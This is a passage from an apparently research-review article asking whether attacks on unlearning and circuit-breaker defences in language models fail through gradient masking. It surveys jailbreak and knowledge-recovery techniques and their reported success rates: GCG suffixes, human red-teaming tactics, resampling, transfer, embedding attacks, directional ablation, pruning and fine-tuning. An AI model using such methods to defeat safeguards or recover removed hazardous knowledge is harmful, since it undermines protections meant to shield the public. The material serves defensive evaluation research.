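People also beat GCG on defences that add no noise, so their success doesn't mean that GCG's gradients were masked. On a different set of harmful requests, people succeeded on 87.9% and GCG on 35.0% against DERTA, which trains a model to refuse even partway through a reply. The researchers warn against comparing success rates between the two sets because the procedures differed. But the pattern suggests that people have advantages over GCG that have nothing to do with gradients, such as the ability to read a reply and change tactics.

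The six automated attacks give a better comparison, and among them the gradient-free attacks did no better than the gradient-guided ones, as one would expect if the gradients were still useful. However, the counts are small, and one more success would have put GCG level with the best of them. Most of these attacks were also built to overcome refusals.

GCG's four successes are interesting because it had failed on both questions in the first test of RMU. But some of the 43 questions may have been easy to answer without an attack, and the study reports no success rate for asking them plainly. It also doesn't report how many the original Llama-3-8B could answer, so the 51.2% doesn't measure how much of that model's knowledge was recovered.

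The testers' comments fit what Łucki and colleagues found. The testers called RMU unusually hard to break and said that fictional framing, normally very effective, worked poorly. They had the most success when they learned which words set off gibberish and then referred to those concepts in other ways. The targeted search automates much the same approach. About 86% of the successful conversations took more than one turn.

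The 22 successful attempts took 20.5 minutes each on average, or about seven and a half hours in total. The testers therefore spent most of the 240 hours on failed attempts or on learning how the model behaved. A malicious user who already knew the best tactic might need much less time, and one with training in biology might get further.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, in which scripted conversations recovered nothing from another RMU version of Llama-3-8B. Most obviously, a script cannot adapt as a person can, but the models also differed. Li, Han and colleagues trained theirs with $\alpha = 5{,}000$ and checked that it kept its general abilities, while the other study used $\alpha = 5$ for biology, which may explain the damage to its model noted earlier.

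### Asking the same question many times

Language models usually choose each token at random, in proportion to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Many evaluations instead take the most probable token every time, so they would usually miss an answer that comes up once in fifty tries.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure this risk by sampling $k$ answers to each question and scoring each answer $S$ from 0 to 1 for how much forgotten knowledge it reveals. Leak@k is the expected score of the most revealing answer:

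$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(S_1, \dots, S_k)\big]$$

If an answer either leaks or doesn't, and leaks with probability $p$, this becomes the chance that at least one of $k$ answers leaks, $1 - (1 - p)^k$. With a 2% chance per answer, that is about 28% over 16 answers ($1 - 0.98^{16}$) and about 73% over 64.

The chance that repeated asking produces a leak has to be calculated separately for each question. If 2% of the questions always produce a leak and the others never do, the average chance of a leak per answer is 2%, but asking again reveals nothing new.

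A researcher could estimate leak@16 by drawing 16 answers and keeping the worst, but the result would vary a lot between attempts. Reisizadeh and colleagues instead draw a larger number $n$, count the $c$ answers that leak, and work out how often a random group of $k$ would include at least one of them:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With 4 leaks in 200 answers, this gives 28.5% for $k = 16$.

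They tested leading unlearning methods on three benchmarks, including WMDP, and found that leakage rose sharply with $k$ in almost every setting. But some apparent leaks may be lucky guesses. One example asks for the new number of a bus route and mentions the old one, 666. Three unlearned models gave irrelevant text when they always took the most probable token, but gave the correct number, 669, in the most revealing of 64 samples. A model retrained without the relevant news articles also produced 669. Leakage counts as recovered knowledge only if it exceeds the leakage from a model that never had the knowledge.

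Guessing matters even more with four-option questions, because a model that picked letters at random would have a 99% chance of giving the right one at least once in 16 tries.

The perplexities reported by Łucki and colleagues suggest that resampling won't help much once RMU's noise has started. At a perplexity of 2,373, a particular three-token answer would have a probability of about one in 13 billion, though other wordings of the answer might be more likely. The perplexity is also an average that includes questions on which the noise never starts, and resampling could still work on those.

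Resampling does not search for prompts, so it tests for gradient masking only indirectly. But it matters when judging a GCG run, because researchers who read only one reply per prompt may discard a prompt that works one time in fifty. Li, Han and colleagues did not limit how often their human testers could query the model, which may have given them another advantage over the automated attacks.

### Prompts carried from one model to another

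A transfer attack avoids the defended model's gradients by finding the prompt on another model. Yuan, Jin and colleagues tested this on unlearned language models in *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (AAAI 2025). They used NPO to make ten copies of Llama-3-8B each forget one target, such as a famous writer. They then ran a GCG-style search for suffixes that made answers containing the forgotten facts more likely. The search used the unlearned model in one condition and the original model in the other, as an attacker without access to the unlearned weights might do.

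Suffixes from the original model worked almost as well. They did slightly better when the attacker had to train on different questions about the same target. The paper reports that attacks without access to the unlearned model recovered answers to 55.2% of questions, but the largest reported gain over no attack was 15.25 points. If both figures use the same scale, the models already scored about 40% or more before the attack.

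The near-tie gives little sign of masked gradients in NPO. If the unlearned model's gradients had been much worse than the original's, the transferred suffixes should have done clearly better. But Yuan and colleagues ran this comparison only on NPO, not on RMU, so it provides no direct evidence about noise-based unlearning.

The same test could easily fail on RMU for reasons unrelated to gradients. The original model has no noise to switch off, so a search on it would not favor suffixes that do so. Attacks on image classifiers did not face this difficulty, because they aimed to fool the defended and undefended models in the same way. The test could also fail on RMU because the suffix comes after the words that trigger the noise.

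Another RMU model is a better source, and Łucki and colleagues tried a transfer of this kind. They gave the questions they had altered using Zephyr-7B to an RMU version of Mixtral-8x7B, a larger model. Accuracy improved "by up to 29%", but they do not say whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. For a model that scored 30% before the attack, a gain of 29 percentage points would give 59%, while a relative increase of 29% would give about 39%.

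Even the smaller gain would suggest that the two RMU models react to some of the same words. Mistral AI trained both Mixtral and the model on which Zephyr is based, so transfer may be easier here than between unrelated models. Even so, an attacker may not need the target model's weights. They could use a public RMU model to prepare altered questions, then try them on a private one through a chat window.

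## Circuit breakers and attacks on input embeddings

Embedding attacks follow the gradient in small steps instead of swapping tokens, so GCG's crude estimates of the effects of token swaps cannot explain their failures. Much of the evidence from these attacks concerns circuit breakers, a method closely related to RMU. Models with circuit breakers first appeared to resist embedding attacks, but an improved version of the attack soon succeeded every time.

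The successful attacks followed gradients, so circuit breakers had not made the gradients useless. Better targets and more thorough scoring account for much of the improvement. Handling badly behaved gradients may also have contributed.

### How circuit breaking differs from RMU

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, extended RMU's approach from hazardous knowledge to harmful output in general. Their method, representation rerouting, trains a model on harmful text to minimise

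$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} = \max\big(0,\ \cos(h, h_0)\big)$$

where $h$ is the activation in the model being trained and $h_0$ is the activation in the original. The loss is zero once the two are at right angles or point in opposing directions. A second term keeps activations on harmless text close to their original values, as in RMU.

RMU pulls every hazardous activation towards one point, whereas circuit breaking pushes each activation away from its original direction without specifying a new one. In the models that Zou, Phan and colleagues used, an activation is a list of 4,096 numbers, and a random direction in that many dimensions typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.016 with any given vector. RMU's random target would therefore nearly satisfy the circuit-breaking loss, but so would many other activations.

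The vanishing-gradient argument that Dang and colleagues made about RMU depends on every hazardous token having nearly the same activation, and there is no reason to expect that under circuit breaking. When Zou, Phan and colleagues tried RMU's loss in their own setup, training failed to converge, so they had no RMU-style model to compare.

The two methods also tend to disrupt the model's activations at different places in the text. RMU's noise can start at a hazardous word in the question, which comes before the suffix, so the suffix cannot affect it. When training circuit breakers into models that already refused harmful requests, Zou, Phan and colleagues often removed the request from the training text and kept only the harmful reply. In one published example, Llama-3-8B's activations from layer 10 on began to change sharply as the model read the start of a harmful reply. A suffix comes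 before the reply, so it can influence those activations. Suffix attacks may therefore work on circuit breakers and still fail on RMU.

### How embedding attacks work

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, append a few freely chosen vectors $e$ to the embeddings of a request and update them all at once:

$$e \leftarrow e - \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_e \mathcal{L})$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the model is likely to produce a chosen reply, usually an opening that agrees to help. This update is called signed gradient descent because it uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Since the step size $\alpha$ is fixed, an entry of 0.000001 moves its coordinate as far as an entry of 1 does.

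Attacks on single requests needed an average of nine updates to make the model begin its response by agreeing. Schwinn and colleagues describe this as four orders of magnitude faster than comparable attacks on tokens.

Signed updates would defeat a defence that merely made all gradients small, but they would not help if the gradient pointed the wrong way. In the earlier example of a steep gate, decoy swaps outweighed the swap that turned off the noise. The same can happen with embeddings, because if some other influence on the loss dominates an entry of the gradient, it also determines that entry's sign.

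### Why the success rate rose to 100%

Zou, Phan and colleagues ran an embedding attack with the same loss as GCG on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, with and without circuit breakers. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, then improved the attack by switching to signed gradient descent, starting from meaningful text, and checking 20 outputs for each request instead of one.

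| Attack on the circuit-broken model | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original embedding attack | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimiser and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| Several outputs checked as well | 100% | 100% |

The new optimiser, signed gradient descent, is the change that most suggests a badly behaved gradient. If circuit breakers made some gradient entries tiny, signed updates would restore the influence of those entries. But Schwinn and colleagues had compared five optimisers before circuit breakers were introduced and found signed gradient descent the most stable, so it may just be a better way to attack embeddings in any model.

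The new starting point could have helped by moving the search off a flat part of the loss surface, or by starting it closer to a working input, which would matter even with perfect gradients. Schwinn and Geisler also found the attack sensitive to its learning rate, which is consistent with a rough loss surface but is also common in optimisation. The figures of 57.2% and 51.7% combine the effects of the optimiser and the starting point, so they are not evidence for one explanation over the other.

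Checking more outputs has nothing to do with gradients, yet it accounts for slightly more than half of the total rise on both models. Even a mediocre attack would be expected to produce most of that rise. If each output had an independent 15% chance of being harmful, at least one of 20 would be harmful 96% of the time. Schwinn and colleagues had seen a similar effect on Llama 2 without circuit breakers, where checking outputs throughout the search raised success from 68.5% to 100%.

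This kind of scoring fits an attacker who can read 20 replies and pick the useful one, but it magnifies grading errors. A grader that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless outputs would report a success on a third of requests after 20 outputs, even if every output were harmless.

The improved attack also reached 100% on the same models without circuit breakers. This confirms that the attack works, but because the success rate was 100% with and without circuit breakers, it cannot show whether they made the attack any harder. Comparing the number of updates needed for each model would be more informative.

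The original results already contained signs of a faulty attack. The embedding attack succeeded on only 80.4% of requests to Llama-3-8B without circuit breakers, although an attack with unlimited freedom should reach 100%, as Athalye and colleagues had argued for image classifiers. On the circuit-broken Mistral-7B, it succeeded on 15.7% of requests, while PAIR, a prompt-rewriting attack that uses only ordinary text and no gradients, succeeded on 23.3%. The comparison is not exact, because PAIR can reword the request and the embedding attack only adds to it, but it was a good reason to distrust the lower number.

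### Better targets for the same search

Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, jailbroke the circuit-broken Llama-3-8B with a single suffix of 16 embeddings. They optimised it on one set of harmful requests, and it succeeded 95% of the time on others. Because the suffix was the same for every request, it could not have contained a separate answer to each one.

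Bailey and colleagues attribute their attack's success to its target output. The earlier attack aimed for a short phrase agreeing to help, whereas theirs aimed for a long harmful reply. With a long target, the loss is higher if the model agrees to help but then produces incoherent text.

They used Adam instead of signed gradient descent. Both methods compensate for the size of each gradient entry, so the result doesn't rule out small gradients, but it does show that the gradients pointed in a useful direction for the attack.

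To find out why the circuit breakers had not triggered, Bailey and colleagues trained monitors to recognise harmful activations in the circuit-broken model. Many of the monitors missed the attack, and some missed it every time, even though the suffix had been optimised only to produce harmful replies. The researchers suggest that the suffix makes the activations look harmless, so they do not trigger the scrambling.

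The evidence for this account is mixed. Monitors that read the activations of the whole reply still detected most attacks, although their scores moved towards those of harmless text. One detector of unusual activations did better on the circuit-broken model than on the ordinary one. The monitors also only approximate the trigger inside the model, which may respond to something else.

If the account is right, the attack resembles the altered spellings that worked against RMU. Both leave the defence in place but prevent it from detecting the topic.

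Better targets also help attacks that use real tokens. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) kept GCG's search and replaced its loss.

1. Collect up to four replies to the current prompt, including the model's most probable reply, a random one and a harmful example supplied by the attacker.
2. Have another language model score how harmful each reply is.
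3. Look for token swaps that make the more harmful replies likelier and the less harmful ones less likely.
4. Adopt the best swap and repeat with new replies.

The success rate rose from 2% to 50% on Llama 3 with circuit breakers and roughly doubled on Llama 3 without them. So the old loss was a poor choice for both models, but especially for the one with circuit breakers.

This is strong evidence that prompts can defeat circuit breakers and that GCG's low score was misleading. It is weaker evidence about gradient masking, because changing the loss also changes the gradients, and the old loss might have been flat as well as badly chosen. It was clearly not flat in an example from another model, Gemma 1.1 7B, where ordinary GCG made the target opening more than 60% likely but the model then finished the reply harmlessly.

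In *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a 2024 post, the developers of FLRT describe an even simpler change that produced a jailbreak. They only replaced the opening phrase used as the target, and the fourth phrase they tried worked. In the discussion of the post, a critic objected that they had chosen the phrase and tested it on the same single request. The developers replied that a working phrase had been very easy to find. Another reader argued that a defence should be judged by its worst case, so even a single failure is informative. One failure is reasonable evidence that a weakness exists, but a test on one request cannot show how much harder circuit breakers make attacks in general.

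The developers also found that circuit breakers raised the refusal rate on a set of harmless but suspicious-sounding prompts from 4% to 38.5%. One refused prompt asked for help getting Covid treatment "without breaking the law". Some of the apparent robustness may therefore come from the model reacting to alarming words.

### An evaluation that discards small gradients

*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2025) proposes a defence called LIRA, which trains a model to represent a harmful instruction as it would represent a similar instruction that leads to a harmless reply. An adversarial version, AdLIRA, trains the early layers to get harmful instructions past the defence and the middle layers to stop them.

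Easley and Farquhar tested these defences with an embedding attack, but they set every gradient entry below a threshold to zero. The threshold was 0.000002 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.00001 for Gemma 2 2B. They explain that without this restriction, embedding attacks "essentially always succeed against all methods".

| Defence | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 95.3% | 86.9% |
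| Circuit breakers | 93.7% | 52.3% |
| LIRA | 75.0% | 18.1% |
| AdLIRA | 49.2% | 9.6% |

These are the success rates of the restricted attack when the attacker controls every embedding dimension. AdLIRA's lead is large but hard to interpret, because the restriction favours defences that mask their gradients. A limit on an attacker normally specifies which inputs are allowed, but this one allows the same inputs and removes some of the information needed to find the successful ones. A defence that only shrank its gradients tenfold would push more gradient entries below the threshold and look more robust, even if every successful input still worked.

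Easley and Farquhar call the threshold small because it is far below 0.025, a low-end estimate of how much token embeddings differ in one coordinate. But the threshold applies to the gradient, which is the change in loss per unit of change in the embedding, while 0.025 is a difference between embeddings. Multiplying the loss by 1,000 multiplies the gradient by 1,000 and leaves the distances between embeddings unchanged. An attacker could therefore avoid most of the restriction by rescaling the loss, while still searching for the same inputs.

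Easley and Farquhar did not use a more conventional cap on distance because successful embeddings had almost the same length and direction as the ones the attack started from, so a cap would have done little to separate strong attacks from weak ones. They interpret their threshold as a limit on how much information the attacker can put into the embeddings. Rounding the embeddings to a fixed grid would impose such a limit directly and let the attacker use any gradient. They also tried restricting how many embedding dimensions the attacker controls, but kept the threshold in place.

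The results show that this attack works less well against AdLIRA than against circuit breakers. To test whether masking is responsible, a researcher could report what share of each model's gradient the threshold removes, or keep the same share of gradient entries for every model.

They also tested PEZ, which optimises embeddings but converts them to real tokens that someone could type. With up to ten attempts per request, it succeeded on 22.2% of requests to Gemma 2 9B with circuit breakers and 1.5% with AdLIRA. But PEZ failed on every string in the original GCG experiments, and even the strengthened version succeeded on only 57.1% of requests to the model with ordinary safety training.

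### Harmful text and recovered knowledge

Someone who uses a model through a chat window cannot submit embeddings. Zou, Phan and colleagues call the embedding attack unrealistically strong, and Schwinn and Geisler treat it as a sanity check on a defence. The attack is a realistic threat when the weights are public, though anyone who has them could also fine-tune the model. For a private model, the 50% success rate with real tokens matters more than the 100% rate with embeddings.

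Attacks on circuit breakers, unlike those on RMU, are also scored by counting harmful replies, and a reply can look harmful while getting the facts wrong. Circuit breaking isn't meant to remove knowledge, so making a circuit-broken model comply is weak evidence about whether knowledge remains in an unlearned model.

Optimised embeddings can force a model to produce text it has never seen. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) made a model output strings of 150 random characters by optimising a single embedding, and more than 400 characters by optimising ten. They also tested models on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. To give the chosen answers, Llama 2 needed an average of 3.07 added embeddings before it was trained on facts about the authors, 2.95 after that training, and between 3.06 and 3.40 after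 various kinds of unlearning. These differences were not statistically significant, so an attack that optimises for a specific answer cannot show whether the model knew it.

Schwinn and colleagues avoided this problem by using target phrases that did not contain the answers when they attacked a version of Llama 2 trained to forget Harry Potter. The original model answered 34.5% of 55 questions correctly, and the unlearned model 3.6%. Their best attack raised the unlearned model's accuracy to 30.9%, recovering 88% of what was lost. An attack optimised on a quarter of the questions reached 28.6% on the rest, so it had not just memorised its training questions.

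However, the attack received credit if any of its many outputs contained the right answer, while the original model had only one try. Sampling 100 replies from the unlearned model without any attack gave 27.8%. Most of the recovered knowledge was therefore available through repeated sampling, and the embedding attack added little.

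## Recovering knowledge by editing activations or weights

Someone who has the weights of an RMU model can recover its lost knowledge without finding a working prompt. They can remove the noise from the activations while the model runs, delete weights that help produce the noise, or fine-tune the model briefly. Removing the noise restored all of Zephyr-7B's lost biology score, and the other two methods restored most of it.

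These results show that the knowledge isn't gone, but not that a prompt can reach it. Suppose a developer added a final step that blanked every answer about viruses. Anyone with the weights could delete that step and get the answers, but no prompt could recover them. Successful edits therefore don't settle whether a model is robust to input-space attacks. They do rule out the possibility that GCG failed because the model had no knowledge left to extract.

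### Removing a direction from the activations

Directional ablation, also called orthogonalization, deletes the part of each activation that points along a chosen direction. Other researchers had used it to stop chat models from refusing requests, and Łucki and colleagues adapted it to unlearning. They ran the original and unlearned models on hazardous questions, averaged each model's activations at every layer $\ell$, and took the difference:

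$$r_\ell = \bar h_\ell^{\text{unlearned}} - \bar h_\ell^{\text{original}}, \qquad \hat r_\ell = \frac{r_\ell}{\lVert r_\ell \rVert}$$

While the unlearned model answered a question, they replaced each activation $h$ at that layer with

$$h' = h - (\hat r_\ell \cdot h)\,\hat r_\ell$$

The new activation has no component along $\hat r_\ell$ and is otherwise unchanged. The method computes no derivatives, so gradient masking cannot affect it.

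Removing a separate direction at each layer raised the RMU model's score on the biology questions from 29.9% to 64.7%; the original model scored 64.4%. The RMU model's MMLU score stayed at about 57%. Arditi and Chughtai had earlier removed one direction at all layers and reached 54.2% on the biology questions.

Editing only the layers RMU had trained (5, 6 and 7) recovered all the knowledge. Editing layer 7 alone recovered 78% of it, with a score of 56.7%.

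The layer-7 result is also evidence against an assumption in Dang and colleagues' vanishing-gradient argument, that everything in the activation except the target $cu$ is random noise. After the edit removes the estimated direction of $u$, the later layers receive only what remains at layer 7, yet the model can still answer most of the questions the original model could. The estimated direction may not match $u$ exactly, but the remainder clearly carries a lot of information about the prompt.

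This doesn't show that GCG's gradients were useful, because in the unedited model the remainder can vary with the prompt while the final output hardly changes.

An attacker may not have the original model, so Łucki and colleagues also estimated the directions from the unlearned model alone, by comparing its activations on hazardous questions with its activations on harmless text. The biology score reached 52.5% when the harmless text came from Wikipedia and 54.6% when it came from MMLU questions, recovering 66% and 72% of the points lost to unlearning. The MMLU score fell by three to five points. One likely reason for the weaker result is that the two kinds of text differ in topic as well as in noise, so the edit also deletes some ordinary information about biology.

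A third choice of direction, the one along which the activations varied most, worked only with Zephyr's chat format. The score was 53.7% with that format and 34.1% without it. An evaluator who tried only the plain format might have concluded that there was little knowledge to recover.

### Deleting weights and fine-tuning briefly

Pruning sets selected weights to zero. Łucki and colleagues scored how much each weight mattered on the hazardous forget set and on MMLU, then pruned weights that mattered only for the forget set. Pruning 0.9% of the weights in an RMU model raised its biology score to 54.0%, probably because the weights that matter most on hazardous text include the ones that produce the noise.

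Deleting weights is unlikely to add knowledge of biology to a model. The choice of which weights to delete carries some information, but that information came from the forget set as a whole, not from the answers to the test questions.

They fine-tuned on small samples from three sources: the forget set, a retain set of general biology papers, and Wikipedia articles. The table gives the biology scores for RMU and for the NPO and DPO models described earlier. All three started between 27.9% and 29.9%.

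| Method of recovery | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading intermediate layers (logit lens) | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Removing a direction at each layer | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Pruning | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set samples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set samples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |

Ten retain-set samples restored 92% of what RMU had removed and lowered the MMLU score by less than two points. With 1,000 samples, all three models recovered fully, so the knowledge was still present even in the NPO model, although NPO looks the most robust in the table and Łucki and colleagues see signs of deeper unlearning in it.

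Successful fine-tuning is only limited evidence that RMU leaves gradients that GCG can use. Fine-tuning on the retain set provides little evidence, because those texts are harmless and RMU adds no noise to them. Fine-tuning on the five forget-set samples is more relevant, because those texts do trigger the noise. But fine-tuning uses gradients with respect to the weights, while GCG needs gradients with respect to the prompt. A weight in a late layer can get a useful gradient even if almost none of the gradient passes back through the noisy layers to the tokens.

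### Why reading the activations found nothing

The logit lens recovered almost none of the unlearned knowledge from the RMU model, but directional ablation recovered all of it. With NPO and DPO, the logit lens recovered more than it did with RMU, and directional ablation recovered less. RMU therefore ranks as the most robust of the three methods under the logit lens and the least robust under directional ablation.

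The logit lens and Li and colleagues' linear probes could both have failed because the noise stops the later layers from computing an answer. The ablation result supports this explanation, since those layers performed as well as the original model's once the noise was removed. The failed probes are therefore no longer good evidence that RMU removed the knowledge.

### Undoing a redirection to "I don't know"

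LUNAR is an unlearning method that also steers activations, but towards a region that produces replies like "I don't know". It retrains a single matrix in one layer. In a 2026 test, researchers attacked a version of Llama-2-7B trained with LUNAR to forget facts from invented legal contracts.

The unlearned model gave the right answer about 5% of the time when asked once. With 16 tries per question, it answered about 30% of the questions correctly at least once. If every question had the same 5% chance on each try, it would have answered 56% of them, so the correct answers were concentrated in some of the questions.

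The first attack used a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO:

1. The model wrote several answers to each question.
2. A program scored each answer by how much its wording overlapped with the correct one.
3. Training made the answers that passed a threshold more likely.

After five passes through the data, single-try success rose from 0.05 to 0.60. Most of the change was in layers before the one LUNAR had edited, which suggests that the model learned to avoid triggering the redirection.

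This attack still uses gradients, but only to reinforce answers the model has already written, not to train it towards answers supplied by the attacker. It can therefore work only if the model sometimes writes a correct answer on its own. However, the scoring program had access to the correct answers, and the rewards passed some of that information to the model. Testing on questions left out of the training would show how much of the gain was recovered knowledge.

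The second attack removed a direction at the edited layer. When the direction came from comparing the original and unlearned weights, success reached 1.00. A blind version used only the unlearned model, comparing its activations on questions it declined to answer with those on questions it answered. The difference was by far the largest at layer 22, the layer LUNAR had changed. Subtracting this difference at half strength raised success to 0.45, while stronger and weaker settings produced garbage or fluent wrong answers.

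The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.988, which still leaves an error about 15% as long as the vector. That error can matter when the vector is long. The choice of strength may explain the rest of the gap.

LUNAR adds no random noise, so these results provide little evidence about noise-based methods, but they do show that RMU is not the only method with this weakness. Anyone who can see the activations can easily find and reverse an edit that sends every forbidden topic in the same direction.

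### Whether the attack supplied the answers

Feng and colleagues object that an evaluation can teach a model the knowledge it then counts as recovered. To support this, they fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before the TOFU questions about invented authors existed, on 100 to 500 of those questions. Its accuracy then rose significantly on questions about other invented authors, who could not have appeared in its training data. Something in how the questions were written must have given the answers away. If this happened in a test of unlearning, a model would seem to retain knowledge that had been removed.

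They raise the same concern about prompts, including the prefixes from enhanced GCG that raised RMU's biology score to 53.9%. A prefix of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits. Storing the right letter for 55% of roughly 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,430 bits, so the prefix could in principle contain those answers.

This calculation shows only what could fit in a prefix, which may be more than the search stored there. The search used six questions, so it had no direct access to the answers to the other 1,267. It could have stored those answers only by extracting them from the original model while comparing activations on the six questions, which is hard to believe.

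Feng and colleagues' experiment is a better argument. They trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B on the WMDP biology questions until it had memorised them, then optimised a prefix on that copy using seven questions. Adding the prefix to questions for the ordinary Llama-3.2-1B raised its score from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as evidence that a prefix can inject knowledge. The prefix may instead have made a small model better at multiple-choice questions in general, and optimising a prefix on the ordinary model would help distinguish the two explanations. Either way, the prefix raised the score by 14 points in a model that had not undergone unlearning, so part of enhanced GCG's 24-point gain on RMU may have the same cause.

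Their other objection is that the results depend on the form of the answers. The enhanced GCG attack reached 53.9% when the model chose a letter but only 26.3% when it had to write the answer out. Fine-tuning attacks showed a similar gap when the evaluator compared the probabilities of the full answer texts instead of the letters, especially for NPO. A restored multiple-choice score therefore overstates what a malicious user would get. But the gap doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, because a model without it couldn't pick the right letters either, unless the test leaks hints.

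The objection about new information is weaker for the RMU results. Feng and colleagues prefer attacks that train on the retain set, although the 62.4% they cite came from the forget set. The retain-set figure is 61.6%, a gain of about 400 correct answers. The ten samples, each at most 1,024 tokens long, contain at most about 10,000 tokens, or 25 for each of those questions. They also come from papers chosen to exclude the hazardous material, so they cannot have taught the model the answers. They could have taught it to exploit hints in the questions, and ruling that out requires a different kind of experiment.

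### Facts that cannot be guessed from one another

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, begin with a strict definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the weights of the trained model, and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if

$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the unlearned weights should not differ in any predictable way.

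Nobody can compute this for a real model, so researchers use a test instead. They collect facts that are nearly independent of each other, such as the years of unrelated events, and make the model unlearn all of them. They then retrain the model on four-fifths of the facts and ask it about the remaining fifth. Retraining may teach the model to stop hiding facts of this kind, but it can't teach the model the facts used in the test.

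The experiment tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B: RMU, gradient difference (which raises the model's loss on the forbidden text), and training the model on wrong answers. Each test used 157 held-out facts and ran twice with different splits, which gives a margin of error of up to 5.5 points. For facts learned in pretraining, including those in a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed, at least 88% of the original accuracy was recoverable after each method.

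That 88% is a ratio of raw accuracies, so it is higher than the recovered share. If the original model scored 65%, guessing alone would give a ratio of 38%. An 88% ratio would then mean an accuracy of 57%, or about 80% of the original model's lead over guessing, which is still most of the knowledge.

A test like this is convincing only if it can also come out the other way. Deeb and Roger checked this with invented people and random birth years, which no model could know in advance:

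- A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after retraining on four-fifths of them, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The retraining therefore leaks very little.
- They taught a model the birthdays while changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them while changing only the second half. The facts had to be still there. Accuracy on them had dropped to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%.
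- When they fine-tuned a model on the birthdays and then applied the three unlearning methods in the usual way, the recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers. It stayed high for RMU.

In the last of these experiments, a recovery rate below 35% is close to chance, so two methods seem to have removed most of the birthdays or hidden them too well for the test to recover. RMU did neither, even though the model had learned the facts recently and they were perhaps easy to remove. Deeb and Roger warn against testing unlearning only on facts added by fine-tuning, because this can make a method look better than it is.

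This test can also miss knowledge. If a method hid each fact differently, learning to reveal some facts might not help reveal the rest.

### Models that never learned the topic

The best control for an attack is a model that never had the knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several such models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on data filtered to remove documents about the biology that WMDP covers. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents without noticeably harming the models' other abilities.

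Fine-tuning these models on Wikipedia text left their WMDP scores unchanged. The same training quickly undid circuit breakers on an unfiltered model. So this kind of fine-tuning doesn't raise WMDP scores by itself, and if it raises them in an unlearned model, the knowledge was probably already there. An unfiltered model treated with RMU would have been a closer comparison, but circuit breaking is a similar method.

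O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the filtered models on biology papers from the WMDP forget set, and the models resisted learning the material through 300 million tokens. The ten-sample attack on RMU used at most about 30,000 tokens, counting repeats. Learning the topic from scratch evidently takes far more text than undoing RMU.

When the researchers optimised a change to the filtered models' activations on 32 practice questions, it was surprisingly effective at raising multiple-choice scores, even though these models had never learned the topic. It failed when the questions came without a list of options. The researchers suspect that the attack taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests, so a higher score after an activation attack may not mean that knowledge was recovered. Directional ablation is less exposed to this problem because nobody optimises the direction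 to produce right answers, but running it on a filtered model would be a simple way to check.

### When unlearning has broken the whole model

Attacks can also fail to recover anything for an uninteresting reason. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) fine-tuned eleven unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B on the same 50 documents from the forget set. The original model scored 69.8% on the biology questions and 65.7% on general ones.

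| Method | Biology, before → after fine-tuning | General questions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 32.9% → 69.4% | 64.7% → 64.6% |
| Adaptive RMU | 26.9% → 68.7% | 61.4% → 64.6% |
| NPO | 52.9% → 69.4% | 62.9% → 64.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% → 24.7% | 26.8% → 28.7% |
| Gradient difference | 24.7% → 27.2% | 24.0% → 25.7% |

Fine-tuning removed 99% of RMU's protection without changing the model's general score, so it undid something specific to the forbidden topic. Gradient ascent and gradient difference had reduced the model to guessing on everything, and fine-tuning on 50 documents was not enough to repair it. As a result, these two look like the only methods that worked if judged by the biology scores alone.

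Ataee and Triantafillou used a single attack setting, deliberately chosen to need little compute, and a longer attack might have succeeded. Deeb and Roger, who used 628 facts and tried several learning rates, also tested RMU at settings so strong that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%. Retraining still recovered most of the forgotten facts. A collapsed model that resists a low-compute attack may therefore still contain the knowledge.

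Fine-tuning can also repair a broken model, which makes a rise in the score harder to interpret. On Zephyr-7B, gradient ascent had again reduced accuracy to near chance on all questions, including the general ones (26.3%). This time the same attack raised accuracy on the forbidden questions by 16.5 points, averaged over biology and cybersecurity. Some of that gain may have come from the model regaining the ability to answer multiple-choice questions. The knowledge behind any real gain must still have been in the weights or come from the 50 documents, but the low score before the attack was a sign of general damage, not selective forgetting. Checking whether general accuracy rises along with the biology score helps to distinguish recovered knowledge from general repair. For RMU on Llama-3.1-8B, general accuracy did not rise.

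## Models trained to resist fine-tuning

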